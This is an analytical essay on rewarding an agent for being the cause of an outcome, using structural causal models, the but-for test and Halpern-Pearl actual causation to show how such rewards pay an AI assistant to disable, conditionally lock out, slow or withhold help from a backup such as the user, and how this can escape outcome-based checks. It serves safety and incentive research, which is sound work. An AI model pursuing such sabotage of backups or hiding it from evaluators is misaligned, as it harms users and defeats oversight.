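# Rewards for being the cause and the incentive to disable backup causes

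## What it means to be the cause, and why an objective would ask for it

Some objectives reward an agent when a result occurs, and others reward it only for being the cause of that result. The difference hardly matters when nobody else could produce the result, but often a colleague, a second machine or the person the agent is supposed to help could. An agent rewarded only for being the cause then risks losing its reward because another person or machine could have done the job without it, and it may gain by disabling them. Whether it does depends on what "the cause" means, how the designer calculates the reward and what the agent is able to do. Relevant work is spread across the philosophy of causation, machine learning and economics.

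Suppose a developer trains an AI programming assistant with a reward for every bug that disappears because of the assistant's work. A user's script crashes whenever it meets an empty file, the assistant suggests a two-line change, and the crashes stop. The user knows the script well and would have found and fixed the fault alone before the end of the day. The bug is fixed that evening, but whether the assistant caused it to be fixed is harder to assess. In an obvious sense it did, because its change is the one in the file, but the script would have worked by evening without it. The user is a *backup cause*, meaning something other than the agent that would bring about the outcome if the agent did not.

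### Causal models and the but-for test

Saying anything exact about such a case requires a way to work out what would have happened otherwise. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that give the values of some variables in terms of others. In the simplest models, each variable is 1 if some event occurs and 0 if it does not. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use the example of a forest fire (F) that occurs if lightning strikes (L) or an arsonist drops a match (M), so that F = max(L, M). They compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language. The values on the right determine the value on the left but not the reverse, so starting the fire in some third way would not change whether lightning struck or the arsonist dropped a match. Some values, such as the weather behind the lightning,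 come from outside the model, and a modeller who is unsure of them can assign them probabilities.

To intervene on a variable in the model, we replace its equation with a fixed value, leave every other equation unchanged and recalculate. This can affect only variables downstream of the one we set. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) gives the example of a rock thrown at a window. If the rock somehow stopped short, the window would stay whole, but somebody would still have thrown the rock.

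For the bug, let A = 1 if the assistant supplies a fix, U = 1 if the user writes one, and F = 1 if the script works by evening. The user steps in only if the assistant does not, so U = 1 − A, and F = max(A, U). In the actual case, A = 1, U = 0, and F = 1. If we intervene to set A = 0, U becomes 1 and F is still 1.

The most familiar test of causation compares these two calculations. An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the event. Courts use the test widely, and the US Supreme Court described it in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". One outcome can have several but-for causes. The court gave the example of a collision that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. Similarly, a user who supplies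 the one log file that the assistant needs and an assistant that reads it correctly are both but-for causes of the repair.

An agent whose action decides whether the outcome happens is *pivotal*. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) connects this idea to the but-for test by proving that a group of agents' actions are a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome, with everything else running as the model prescribes. The assistant had no such strategy, because the script was going to work by evening whatever the assistant did. It therefore did not cause the repair by the but-for test.

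### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Readers may disagree about whether that verdict gives too little credit, but the same test gives an answer that almost nobody accepts in a well-known story, which Halpern and Hitchcock credit to the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later.

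In the equations, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Both children throw. If Suzy's throw is set to 0, her rock no longer hits, but Billy's does and the bottle still shatters, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Billy's throw is not one either, since without it Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle. Yet any witness would say Suzy's throw broke it. Hitchcock notes that this defect in the but-for test has been common knowledge since at least 1925.

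This pattern is called *preemption*: one process brings about the outcome and so prevents a backup that would otherwise have done it. The backup need not have started. In one of Hitchcock's versions, Billy lets Suzy go first and would throw only if she did not (early preemption). In the bottle story, his rock is already in the air when hers lands (late preemption). The bug example can take either form. Preemption is early if the user is waiting to see what the assistant proposes, and late if the user is halfway through debugging when the assistant's fix arrives.

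Preemption differs from *symmetric overdetermination*, in which two causes, each sufficient alone, operate together and neither stops the other from acting. For example, both rocks strike at the same instant, or lightning and a match set fire to the same forest. Again, neither is a but-for cause, but here a witness couldn't single one out as the cause, and most people would call both causes.

The witness who points at Suzy is identifying the *actual cause*, the event that brought about the outcome in this case, even if a backup would otherwise have done so. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that several formal definitions of actual cause still disagree on standard cases. Part of the difficulty is that the answer depends on how detailed the model is. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, with a rule that the bottle shatters if either child throws,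 then the late preemption story and the simultaneous hits have the same model, and every definition gives the same answer for both. To distinguish them, the model needs variables for whose rock hit. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective because the choice of variables is subjective, even though the equations among the chosen variables are a matter of fact.

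The but-for test is less sensitive to how the model is built. It gives the same verdict on Suzy however many intermediate steps the modeller adds, as long as the model is right about what would have happened without her throw. But the verdict does depend on how the outcome is described. The assistant made no difference to whether there was a working script by evening, but it probably affected whether there was one within ten minutes. Someone who writes a reward in code has to settle such questions, and might well prefer a crude test with a definite answer.

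### Reasons to reward causation

People usually write "be the cause" into an objective unintentionally, by using an ordinary word that implies it. Helping somebody, preventing an accident and persuading a voter all involve causing something, and an agent that merely stood nearby while it happened has done none of these. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, which opens a series of posts on causal models of AI systems, makes the similar point that influence, intention, harm and manipulation all build on causality, so a specification that uses these terms already includes causation.

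Designers may also have deliberate reasons to reward an agent for being the cause. An agent gets an *outcome reward* whenever the outcome happens, whoever caused it, but gets a *but-for reward* only when the outcome happens and would not have happened without the agent's act. Calculating a but-for reward requires a *baseline*, the imagined case without the agent's contribution.

The simplest argument for the but-for reward is that it avoids paying for results that would have happened anyway. Suppose a client pays a contractor $100 for every bug fixed in a month, no matter who fixes it. Fifty bugs are fixed, but the client's own staff would have fixed thirty of them without the contractor. The client has therefore wasted $3,000 of the $5,000 it paid. For the same amount, it could have offered $250 for each of the twenty bugs that needed the contractor.

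Outcome rewards can also encourage free-riding. A contractor who does no work all month still collects $3,000, and when everyone on a team gets the same outcome reward, each member can hope that the others will do the work. Under a but-for reward, a contractor or team member who does nothing receives nothing.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, at least for an agent that weighs effort against pay. At $100 a bug, working on a bug that the staff would fix anyway adds nothing to the contractor's income under either scheme, and working on one that nobody else would fix adds $100 under either. The return on effort is therefore the same, provided that the contractor cannot change what the staff would do. The real advantage of the but-for reward is that it saves the client money, which the client can use to raise the rate. If a bug that nobody else would fix takes $150 worth of effort,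 the contractor has a reason to fix it at $250 but not at $100.

Cause-based rewards can also direct effort to where it is needed. A contract that instead pays for participation, say $100 for every bug the contractor personally closes, encourages the contractor to pick the easiest bugs, which are likely to be the ones the staff could have handled. A but-for reward removes that incentive. An outcome reward does too, if the contractor knows which bugs need their help.

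A learning system usually has to work out from its rewards which of its actions helped, and a reward that arrives whatever it does carries no information about that. Machine learning researchers call this problem credit assignment, and some of their rules for it resemble the but-for reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) reviews an earlier method, COCOA, which scores an action as P(reward | situation, action) / P(reward | situation) − 1. An action scores zero if it leaves the chance of reward the same as under the system's usual behaviour. The paper also sets out a condition under which, of two actions with equal causal effect, the one the system would have taken anyway gets less credit. However, both rules compare the agent with its own usual behaviour, not with another agent that could do the job, so they support the case for but-for rewards only by analogy. Some training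 methods do reward an agent for its effect on other agents. *MAGIC* (2026), for instance, adds such a reward when training agents that work in teams.

There is a decent case for rewarding an agent for being the cause, and a careful designer might do it. But the case depends on the assumption that the contractor could not change what the staff would do, and a capable agent may well be able to.

### What an incentive is

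Whether such an agent has an incentive to interfere depends on the best available policy, where a policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* roughly as follows. In this definition, the agent's decision is split into two copies, one that affects the world only through some variable X and one that affects it through every other route. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, changing the copy that acts through X would change the expected reward. Controlling X is then a means to reward rather than a side effect of something else the agent does.

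Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect what the user clicks, so the system may gain by shifting the opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows this kind of incentive, an instrumental control incentive, on a variable X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. They propose breaking the chain by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a control incentive on all later states and rewards, whereas the paper's method gives it one only on the current step.

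Suppose the assistant can affect the user's ability to fix the bug, for instance by explaining the fault or by deleting the log file. The user's ability affects both an outcome reward and a but-for reward, so under either one a chain runs from the assistant's decision through that ability to the reward. The diagram therefore shows that the assistant may have a reason to influence the user, but not whether it gains by making the user more able or less able. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that their results do not cover the relative strength of incentives. Working out the direction and size of the incentive requires numbers.

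An incentive describes what an optimal policy would gain, and a given system may never act on it. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, treats incentives as only some of the forces that shape behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment. An assistant that cannot delete files will not delete the log file, and one that never happens to try it in training may never learn to. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward during training strengthens whatever habits of thought preceded it, so the trained agent need not value reward at all. On that view, an assistant that earned but-for rewards might just have become good at fixing bugs. Still, training tends to favour policies that collect more reward, and if disabling the backup increases reward, a long enough search has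 some chance of finding that strategy. That seems enough reason to ask how much reward it would add.

### The standard example

In a simple model, an agent's attempt at a task succeeds with probability p = 0.9, and a backup works with probability q = 0.8. The outcome happens if at least one of them works. In the bug example, p is the chance that the assistant's change would fix the crash, and q is the chance that the user would have fixed it alone by evening. Which of them fixes it first doesn't change the outcome, but it can affect which one counts as the actual cause.

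The two probabilities are illustrative. Both are deliberately high, with the agent somewhat more likely to succeed than the backup, but the backup good enough that the agent is often unnecessary. The model also treats the attempt and the backup as independent, so the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of success. This is probably its least realistic feature, since a bug the assistant can't fix is likely to be hard for the user too.

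## Why a but-for reward pays an agent to disable the backup

Under a but-for reward, the agent in the standard example earns nothing for most of its successes, because the backup would usually have succeeded too. If it disables the backup before its attempt, it earns five times as much on average. The calculations below are original and use the probabilities of success already given, p = 0.9 for the agent's attempt and q = 0.8 for the backup.

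### Solving the standard example

To apply the but-for test, an evaluator must decide what to remove from the actual case. Suppose the evaluator removes only the agent's final attempt and keeps everything else, including the agent's earlier actions. In the bug example, the evaluator asks whether the script would have worked by evening if the assistant had never submitted its change. Most people would probably apply the test this way if nobody had warned them about sabotage.

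The attempt and the backup can each work or fail, so there are four cases.

| Case | Probability | If the agent leaves the backup alone | If the agent disables the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would work | 0.72 | Outcome, no reward | Outcome and reward |
| Only the attempt would work | 0.18 | Outcome and reward | Outcome and reward |
| Only the backup would work | 0.08 | Outcome, no reward | No outcome, no reward |
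| Neither would work | 0.02 | No outcome, no reward | No outcome, no reward |

If the agent leaves the backup alone, the outcome happens with probability 0.98. The agent earns the reward only when its attempt works and the backup would have failed, so if a full reward is 1, its expected reward is p(1 − q) = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The attempt also raises the chance of the outcome by 0.18, from 0.8 to 0.98, so in this case the reward measures what the designer wanted.

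If the agent disables the backup first, the outcome happens only when the agent's attempt works, with probability p = 0.9, and the agent gets the credit whenever it happens. Its expected reward rises by p − p(1 − q) = pq = 0.72, the probability that both the attempt and the backup would have worked. The agent therefore gains from disabling the backup whenever it gives up less than pq, or 72% of a full reward, to do so.

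Disabling the backup harms everyone else when only the backup would have worked. That case has probability (1 − p)q = 0.08, and without the backup it ends in failure. The agent loses no but-for reward, because it would have earned none in that case anyway. Under an outcome reward, disabling the backup would lower the agent's expected reward from 0.98 to 0.90, so the agent would do better to leave the backup alone even if disabling it took no effort. A designer can combine the two rewards, but the outcome reward then needs enough weight to offset the but-for reward gained by disabling the backup.

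The threshold pq rises with both probabilities, so the incentive is strongest when a capable agent works alongside a reliable backup, an arrangement a cautious designer might well choose. Sabotage by a more capable agent is also harder to notice. With p = 0.99, disabling the backup gains the agent 0.79 but lowers the success rate only from 0.998 to 0.99.

The agent gains even from partly disabling the backup. Each percentage point it takes off q adds 0.9 of a percentage point to its expected reward. If it lowers q from 0.8 to 0.6, its reward doubles from 0.18 to 0.36, while the success rate drops only from 0.98 to 0.96. This may matter for systems that learn by trial and error, because a policy that happens to interfere slightly with the backup earns slightly more, so training could lead to sabotage in small steps.

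### Conditional disabling

If an agent disables the backup outright and its own attempt then fails, the outcome doesn't occur and the agent can't get credit for it. The agent can avoid this loss by *conditional disabling*, or arranging for the backup to fail only if the agent does not act. A dead man's switch on a train works similarly, applying the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. In the bug example, the assistant could leave a process running that locks the user out of the script at noon unless the assistant has submitted a change by then.

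Suppose the agent installs such a device and then makes its attempt. The device does not fire, the backup stays available, and the outcome happens with probability 0.98, the same as if the agent had not installed the device. The evaluator then considers what would have happened without the attempt. The device would have fired, the backup would have failed, and the outcome would not have happened. Every actual success therefore depended on the attempt, so the agent's expected but-for reward is 0.98.

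This total includes the 8% of cases in which the attempt fails and the backup fixes the problem. The attempt still passes the but-for test in these cases, because the device would have stopped the backup if the agent had made no attempt. Compared with leaving the backup alone, the agent gains 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80, which equals q. Even an incompetent agent, with p = 0, could earn 0.80 by installing the device, making a token attempt and letting the backup fix the problem.

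Conditional disabling in effect turns the but-for reward back into an outcome reward. One reason for using a but-for reward was to keep the client from paying for results that would have happened anyway, but with conditional disabling the client pays for all of them.

An evaluator can't detect the device from outcome statistics, because the success rate is 0.98 with or without it. Records from before the agent arrived don't help either, since they only show that the backup works 80% of the time without the device. A better check is to cancel some of the agent's attempts at the last moment, after it has had the chance to interfere. A rigged backup would then always fail, while an intact one would succeed 80% of the time. An intact backup would fail on three cancelled attempts in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). However, if the backup is rigged, the user gets no result whenever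 the evaluator cancels an attempt.

An evaluator that calculates the but-for reward by re-running a saved copy of the environment without the agent's attempt would already have a record of how often the backup succeeds alone. Either kind of disabling would lower that rate from 0.8 to 0. A smaller fall would be hard to interpret, because an agent that moved on to harder problems, as the designer hoped, would also lower the rate.

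### What a causal diagram can show

A designer may not know p and q, but can still use the graphical test in Everitt and colleagues. The test looks for a chain of arrows from the decision through a variable to the reward, so the designer needs to know only which variables affect which.

The proof has two parts. If there is no such chain, either the decision cannot affect the variable or the variable cannot affect the reward, so the agent cannot change its reward by acting through the variable. For the case where there is a chain, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) constructs a model in which every variable along the chain copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The reward then equals the agent's decision, which can be 0 or 1. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, and if the copy of the decision that acts through the variable changes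 to 0, the reward falls to 0.

This construction proves that some model with the given arrows contains the incentive, but a designer's actual case may differ. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a graph, which contains only the arrows, from a model, which adds the variables' possible values and the probabilities that connect them. If q were 0 in the standard example, the graph would be the same, but the backup would never work, so the agent would gain nothing by disabling it.

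In the graph for the outcome reward, the agent's plan is a single decision that covers whether to disable the backup and whether to make an attempt. Arrows run from the decision to the attempt and the backup, from each of those to the outcome, and from the outcome to the reward. One path therefore runs from the decision through the backup and the outcome to the reward.

The but-for reward also depends on an imagined outcome, so its graph needs a second half. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses such a "twin graph" for a different purpose. In its example, a system that recommends posts receives a penalty for moving users' opinions away from what they would have been if it had shown inert posts. One half of the graph contains the actual posts and opinions, the other contains the inert posts and imagined opinions, and the penalty depends on both. For the but-for reward,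 one half contains the actual outcome and the other contains the outcome without the agent's attempt.

In Carey's graph, however, no arrow leads from the system's actual decision into the imagined half, so the system cannot tamper with the standard of comparison. Here the evaluator deletes only the final attempt, so whatever the agent did to the backup beforehand carries over. The graph therefore has a second chain from the decision through the backup to the imagined outcome and then to the reward.

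The two chains change the reward in opposite directions. In this model the attempt can help but never hurt, so the but-for reward equals the actual outcome minus the imagined one. Disabling the backup lowers the chance of the actual outcome by 0.08, which reduces the expected reward by 0.08. It also lowers the chance of the imagined outcome from 0.8 to 0, which increases the expected reward by 0.80. The net increase is the 0.72 found earlier. Conditional disabling affects only the imagined outcome, so it increases the expected reward by the full 0.80.

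Neither the graphical test nor the full definition of an instrumental control incentive can identify this conflict, because each gives the same answer for both rewards. The full definition involves changing only the copy of the decision that acts through the backup. If the agent can interfere with the backup only by disabling it, the best plan under the outcome reward is to attempt the task and leave the backup alone, which gives an expected reward of 0.98. Changing "leave alone" to "disable" lowers this to 0.90, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the backup. Under the but-for reward, the best plan is to attempt the task and disable the backup, which gives 0.90. Restoring the backup lowers this to 0.18, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive here too, but now it gains by disabling the backup instead of leaving it working.

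Similarly, Carey notes that the penalty for moving users' opinions gives the system an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, because the system gains by keeping them close to the baseline.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their post on incentives that treating the whole plan as one decision hides which step an incentive belongs to. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens only on the digits 9, 9. An agent that has entered 9 has a control incentive on the second digit, but one that has entered 8 does not, since the lock will stay shut regardless. Similarly, disabling the backup earns nothing unless the agent goes on to make an attempt, so an agent that expects somebody else to handle the task has no reason to disable it, at least if its reward depends only on its own attempt.

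The test also leaves out side effects. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman criticise the idea that removing a control incentive on users' opinions would stop a system from manipulating them. In the discussion of their post, one of the framework's developers agrees that an agent may still change a variable that has no control incentive while pursuing something else. For instance, an assistant might break the user's debugging tools only because its repair needs a newer version of some library.

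*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that helps separate such accidents from sabotage. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if it would be content with some other policy were the same effect guaranteed anyway. Suppose that disabling the backup reduces the agent's total reward by 0.1. If the backup were certain to fail anyway, the agent would earn 0.9 by leaving it alone and 0.8 by disabling it, so it would leave it alone. By this definition, then, the agent disables the backup intentionally. The assistant that needs the library would install it even if the tools were certain to break, so it does not break them intentionally. But under a but-for reward, the accident also raises the assistant's reward, and training may reinforce it whether or not anything in the system counts as an intention.

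### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument holds whether or not the attempt and the backup succeed independently. The gain from disabling the backup outright is the probability that both would have worked. The attempt fails in 10% of cases and the backup in 20%, so at least one fails in between 20% and 30% of cases, and the gain is between 0.70 and 0.80.

At the upper end of that range, the user can fix only bugs that the assistant can fix too. This is probably closer to real programming than independence is, and it makes the problem worse. The success rate is then 0.9 with or without the backup, so disabling the backup outright doesn't change the outcome statistics, and an outcome reward no longer gives the agent a reason to keep it working.

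The argument depends more heavily on the assumption that the evaluator judges the backup as the agent left it. Suppose the evaluator instead relies on old records and rewards the agent with its success rate minus 0.8, whatever has happened to the backup since. Disabling the backup would then lower the expected reward from 0.18 to 0.10. A baseline that removes all of the agent's behaviour, including the sabotage, would also eliminate the gain, although such baselines have their own difficulties.

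Conditional disabling also requires the evaluator to include the device when working out what would have happened without the attempt. A person who only considers whether the user was good enough to fix the bug would overlook the device and give no extra reward for it. An evaluator who re-runs the environment without the attempt would trigger the device and give the full reward. The more faithful method of calculating what would have happened is therefore easier to exploit, unless somebody also inspects the re-runs.

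An agent that plans its sabotage acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. The definitions of intention that Carey discusses likewise use a model of the agent's beliefs rather than of the world. An agent that overestimates its user could lock them out of a script they had no chance of fixing and gain nothing, while one that underestimates its user may leave a good backup in place. During training, however, the reward depends on the actual value of q, so repeated experience would tend to correct both mistakes.

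### Harmless ways to become pivotal

Disabling the backup is only one way for an agent to become pivotal. The designer of a but-for reward hopes the agent will instead look for problems nobody else can solve. Suppose the agent has time for one task and can choose between the standard one and a harder one, where its attempt would succeed with probability 0.5 and the backup's with probability 0.1. The agent does better to choose the harder task, where its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 rather than 0.18, although it will fail more often. This choice is also better for everyone else, because it raises the expected number of successes across the two tasks from 1.08 to 1.35.

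The chance to sabotage the backup can undo this. If the agent can disable the standard task's backup without losing any reward, that task becomes worth 0.9 to it, twice as much as the harder one. The agent then abandons the harder task, and the expected number of successes falls to 1.0, barely more than the 0.9 that the two backups would achieve with no agent. The harder task still offers some protection. An agent that could earn 0.45 from it without sabotage gains by switching only if disabling the standard task's backup takes less than 0.45 off its reward. Without the harder task, that limit would be 0.72.

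An agent can also wait to see whether the backup fails before it acts. With a single task and no penalty for effort, it gains nothing by waiting, because its expected reward is 0.18 either way. Waiting helps when the agent can't attempt every task. Suppose there are five standard tasks and it can attempt only one. If it picks one at random, its expected reward is still 0.18. If it first sees which backups fail, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one task where the backup has failed, and its expected reward rises to about 0.61. The expected number of successes also rises, from 4.18 to about 4.61.

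This is harmless only if the delay does no harm. A user who spends the afternoon failing to fix a bug might have preferred to hear from the assistant at lunchtime. If the reward depends only on whether the script works by evening, the lost afternoon does not reduce the assistant's reward. A designer could define the outcome more precisely, as a working script within ten minutes. The user would then be a much weaker backup, and the assistant would have a reason to be quick.

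Withholding help is a third possibility. If the agent can tell that the backup will work, it earns nothing by trying, so it does better not to try if trying takes any effort. When it can't tell, it should try only if the effort lowers its utility by less than 0.18. That seems sensible if the reward reflects how much the outcome is worth, because the agent then saves effort that would have added too little to be worthwhile.

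In a less innocent version, the agent withholds help from the backup itself. Suppose the backup is a colleague, and the agent has a note that would raise the colleague's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9. Passing it on would halve the agent's expected reward, from 0.18 to 0.09. Few people would call keeping quiet sabotage, and a rule against damaging the backup would not cover it, but the agent gains from it for the same reason it would gain from sabotage.

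### When disabling the backup does not pay

The agent cannot gain by disabling a backup that it cannot reach. Carey and colleagues distinguish between what an agent would benefit from controlling and what it can control. A chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to cause it. If the backup runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot access, the graph has no arrow from the decision to the backup, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the backup. The agent would still earn 0.72 more if the backup failed. If a later change in the agent's permissions or abilities brought the backup within reach, the incentive would appear without any change to the reward.

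Disabling the backup may also take more resources than the reward is worth. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) discusses a related case, in which a car-making agent could press or disable its own stop button. If doing so uses up resources and the agent makes fewer cars as a result, the lost production discourages it. The paper recommends designs that maximise the physical resources needed to disable the button, such as an encrypted stop signal that the agent could fake only by cracking the code or stealing the key.

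A similar penalty could protect a backup, but it would probably have to be much larger. In the stop-button case, a separate term in the agent's reward cancels its usual incentive to press or disable the button, so a modest penalty can be enough to deter the agent from disabling it. Nothing cancels the incentive created by a but-for reward, so the penalty has to exceed 0.72 of a full reward on a single task, and more if one act of sabotage disables the backup for many tasks. If deleting one set of credentials removes the backup for a hundred tasks, the agent gains up to 72 full rewards.

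Punishment works the same way, but the designer has to allow for undetected sabotage. If the designer detects one case in ten, the penalty must be more than 7.2 full rewards to make the expected penalty exceed 0.72. A milder policy is to cancel the agent's credit for any task on which it was caught. If d is the chance of detection, an agent that disables the backup expects p(1 − d), while one that leaves it alone expects p(1 − q). The policy therefore deters sabotage only if d is greater than q. In the standard example, the designer would have to catch more than 80% of cases, and a more reliable backup would require a higher detection rate.

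Finally, the backup may be too weak to be worth disabling. With q = 0.05, the agent already expects 0.855 without interfering and could gain only 0.045 by disabling the backup outright, so a small drawback or risk would deter it. A weak agent, however, can still have a strong incentive to disable a good backup conditionally. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, it would gain only 0.08 by outright disabling but 0.80 by conditional disabling, because the gain from conditional disabling depends only on how good the backup is.

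## What changes when the reward goes to the actual cause

If a but-for reward encourages sabotage, a designer might instead reward the agent whenever it is the actual cause of the outcome. An assistant whose change fixes the bug would then earn the reward even if the user could have fixed it too. If the backup acts only after the agent has failed, the agent no longer gains by disabling it outright. If the agent and the backup work at the same time, the agent still gains by disabling the backup and can also gain by slowing it down. The size of the gain depends on how the designer defines an actual cause and how much detail the evaluator records. The expected rewards below are also original calculations.

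### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The most influential definitions come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published one in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. An event is an actual cause of an outcome under this modified definition if it meets three conditions:

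1. The event and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change the event, the outcome does not occur.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette may be a cause of a fire, but dropping it and sneezing is not.

If the set in the second condition is empty, the condition is just the but-for test. Otherwise, the evaluator can hold fixed the fact that a backup did not step in and ask whether, given that fact, the outcome depended on the event.

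In the story of the bottle, both children throw, but only Suzy's rock hits. To test Suzy's throw, we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0 and suppose that she did not throw. Neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause. If we suppose instead that Billy did not throw, Suzy's rock still hits. The bottle breaks whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not an actual cause.

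The test of Suzy's throw relies on an odd imagined case in which Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses. Halpern defends this by arguing that people who say Suzy was the cause point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

The same is true of the standard example if the user waits to see whether the assistant's change works. When it does, the user never writes a fix. If we hold that fact constant and remove the assistant's change, the script still crashes, so the assistant is the actual cause whenever its change works. This happens with probability p = 0.9, however good the user is. Disabling the user also gives an expected reward of 0.9, so the assistant gains nothing by it. The assistant also gains nothing by withholding a note that would help a colleague.

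But the assistant also has no reason to protect the backup. If it accidentally broke the user's debugging tools, the success rate would fall from 0.98 to 0.90 while its expected reward stayed the same.

The new reward also lacks a benefit of the old one, which encouraged the agent to look for problems that nobody else could solve. In the earlier choice between two tasks, the agent now expects a reward of 0.9 from the standard task and 0.5 from the harder one, so it chooses the standard task, even though choosing the harder one would produce more successes overall.

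Conditional disabling still raises the agent's expected reward, though usually by much less. It makes every success depend on the attempt, even when the backup produces it, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. The expected reward therefore rises from 0.90 to 0.98, a gain of (1 − p)q = 0.08, compared with a gain of 0.80 under the but-for reward. For an incompetent agent with p = 0, however, the gain is still the full 0.80.

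The modified definition also creates a loophole that the but-for test does not have. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in somebody's coffee. An assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the bodyguard counts as a cause of the victim's survival. Yet without the antidote there would have been no poison. Similarly, an assistant could install an update that triggers a fault in another program and also protects the script against that fault. The script would have worked without the update, but the assistant would earn a reward for keeping it working.

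Halpern suggests avoiding this verdict by ignoring imagined cases that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one where the assassin adds poison without the antidote. To do this for a reward, an evaluator would have to decide in advance which cases are normal.

### When the agent and the backup race

Many backups work at the same time as the assistant instead of waiting. For example, the user may also be debugging the script, and whoever finishes first fixes it. The same definition covers this case because, as Halpern notes, outside circumstances in the model can determine whose rock hits first.

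Let r be the probability that the agent finishes first when both attempts would succeed. The agent earns the reward if only its attempt would succeed, or if both would and it finishes first, so its expected reward is p(1 − q) + pqr. With r = 1, this is 0.9, the same as when the backup waits. With r = 0, it is 0.18, the same as under the but-for reward. If each is equally likely to finish first, r = 0.5 and the expected reward is 0.54.

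Disabling the backup would raise the expected reward to 0.9, a gain of pq(1 − r) = 0.36, which is half of the threshold pq under the but-for reward. But the agent can gain almost as much by winning more races. If r increases to 0.9, the expected reward rises to 0.828, and disabling the backup would then add only 0.072.

An agent can raise r by working faster or by slowing its rival. Suppose that, in the cases where both would succeed, each takes an hour on average and always has the same chance of finishing in the next minute, however long it has been working. The script is fixed after 30 minutes on average. The assistant could win nine races in ten by becoming nine times as fast, which would cut the average wait to 6 minutes, or by making the user nine times as slow, which would raise it to 54 minutes. Its reward is 0.828 either way.

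The success rate is also the same, provided the user still finishes by evening when needed. An evaluator would have to look at completion times to notice the difference. If some delays make the user miss the deadline, q falls as well, and the assistant's reward rises further.

Slowing someone down may not look like sabotage. The assistant could send the user long explanations to review, lock the file while it works, or even politely ask the user to leave the bug to it. If the user agrees to wait while the assistant tries first, r rises to 1 and the assistant gains 0.36, as much as it would by disabling the user. The request might be sensible, since it avoids duplicated work, but in the example above it doubles the average wait to an hour when both would have succeeded.

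The agent may also do worse work to finish first. Suppose it can raise r from 0.5 to 0.9 by rushing, but its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Its expected reward rises from 0.54 to 0.552, while the overall success rate falls from 0.98 to 0.92.

Ties need a separate rule. If lightning and a match ignite a forest together and either would have been enough, neither is an actual cause under the modified definition. Halpern calls each *part of a cause*, since the outcome changes only if both change. If the designer rewards only whole causes and every race ends in a tie, the agent earns the reward only when the backup would have failed, so the gain from disabling the backup returns to 0.72. Rewarding parts of causes removes that gain. It also seems closer to ordinary usage, because Halpern observes that what people call causes are often parts of causes under the definition.

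### Four definitions and the incentives they create

*Switches* are another kind of case, besides preemption and ties, in which the outcome would have happened anyway. In an example that Halpern takes from Hall, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Unlike Suzy's throw, which broke the bottle, the engineer's flip only changed the train's route, and most people would not call it a cause of the arrival.

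Lee and Bareinboim compare several definitions of actual causation on cases of preemption, switches and overdetermination. As they restate the definition by Beckers and Vennekens (BV), the event must lead to the outcome through a chain in which each step is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the next. There must also be an alternative to the event that would not have led to the outcome through any such chain. CNESS, a later definition by Beckers, relaxes the second requirement so that the alternative only has to fail to lead to the outcome along the path the actual event took.

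Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, *productive actual causation*, combines a chain of causes with a form of the but-for test. To show that the outcome depends on the event, the evaluator may change other variables, but only ones the event does not affect. Every step between the event and the outcome must also be a cause of the outcome, and the alternative to the event must not satisfy the same conditions.

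The table gives the verdicts, with the but-for test added for comparison.

| Definition | Is Suzy's throw a cause? | Is a switch a cause? | Are simultaneous hits causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Yes | Yes | Only jointly |
| BV | No | No | Yes |
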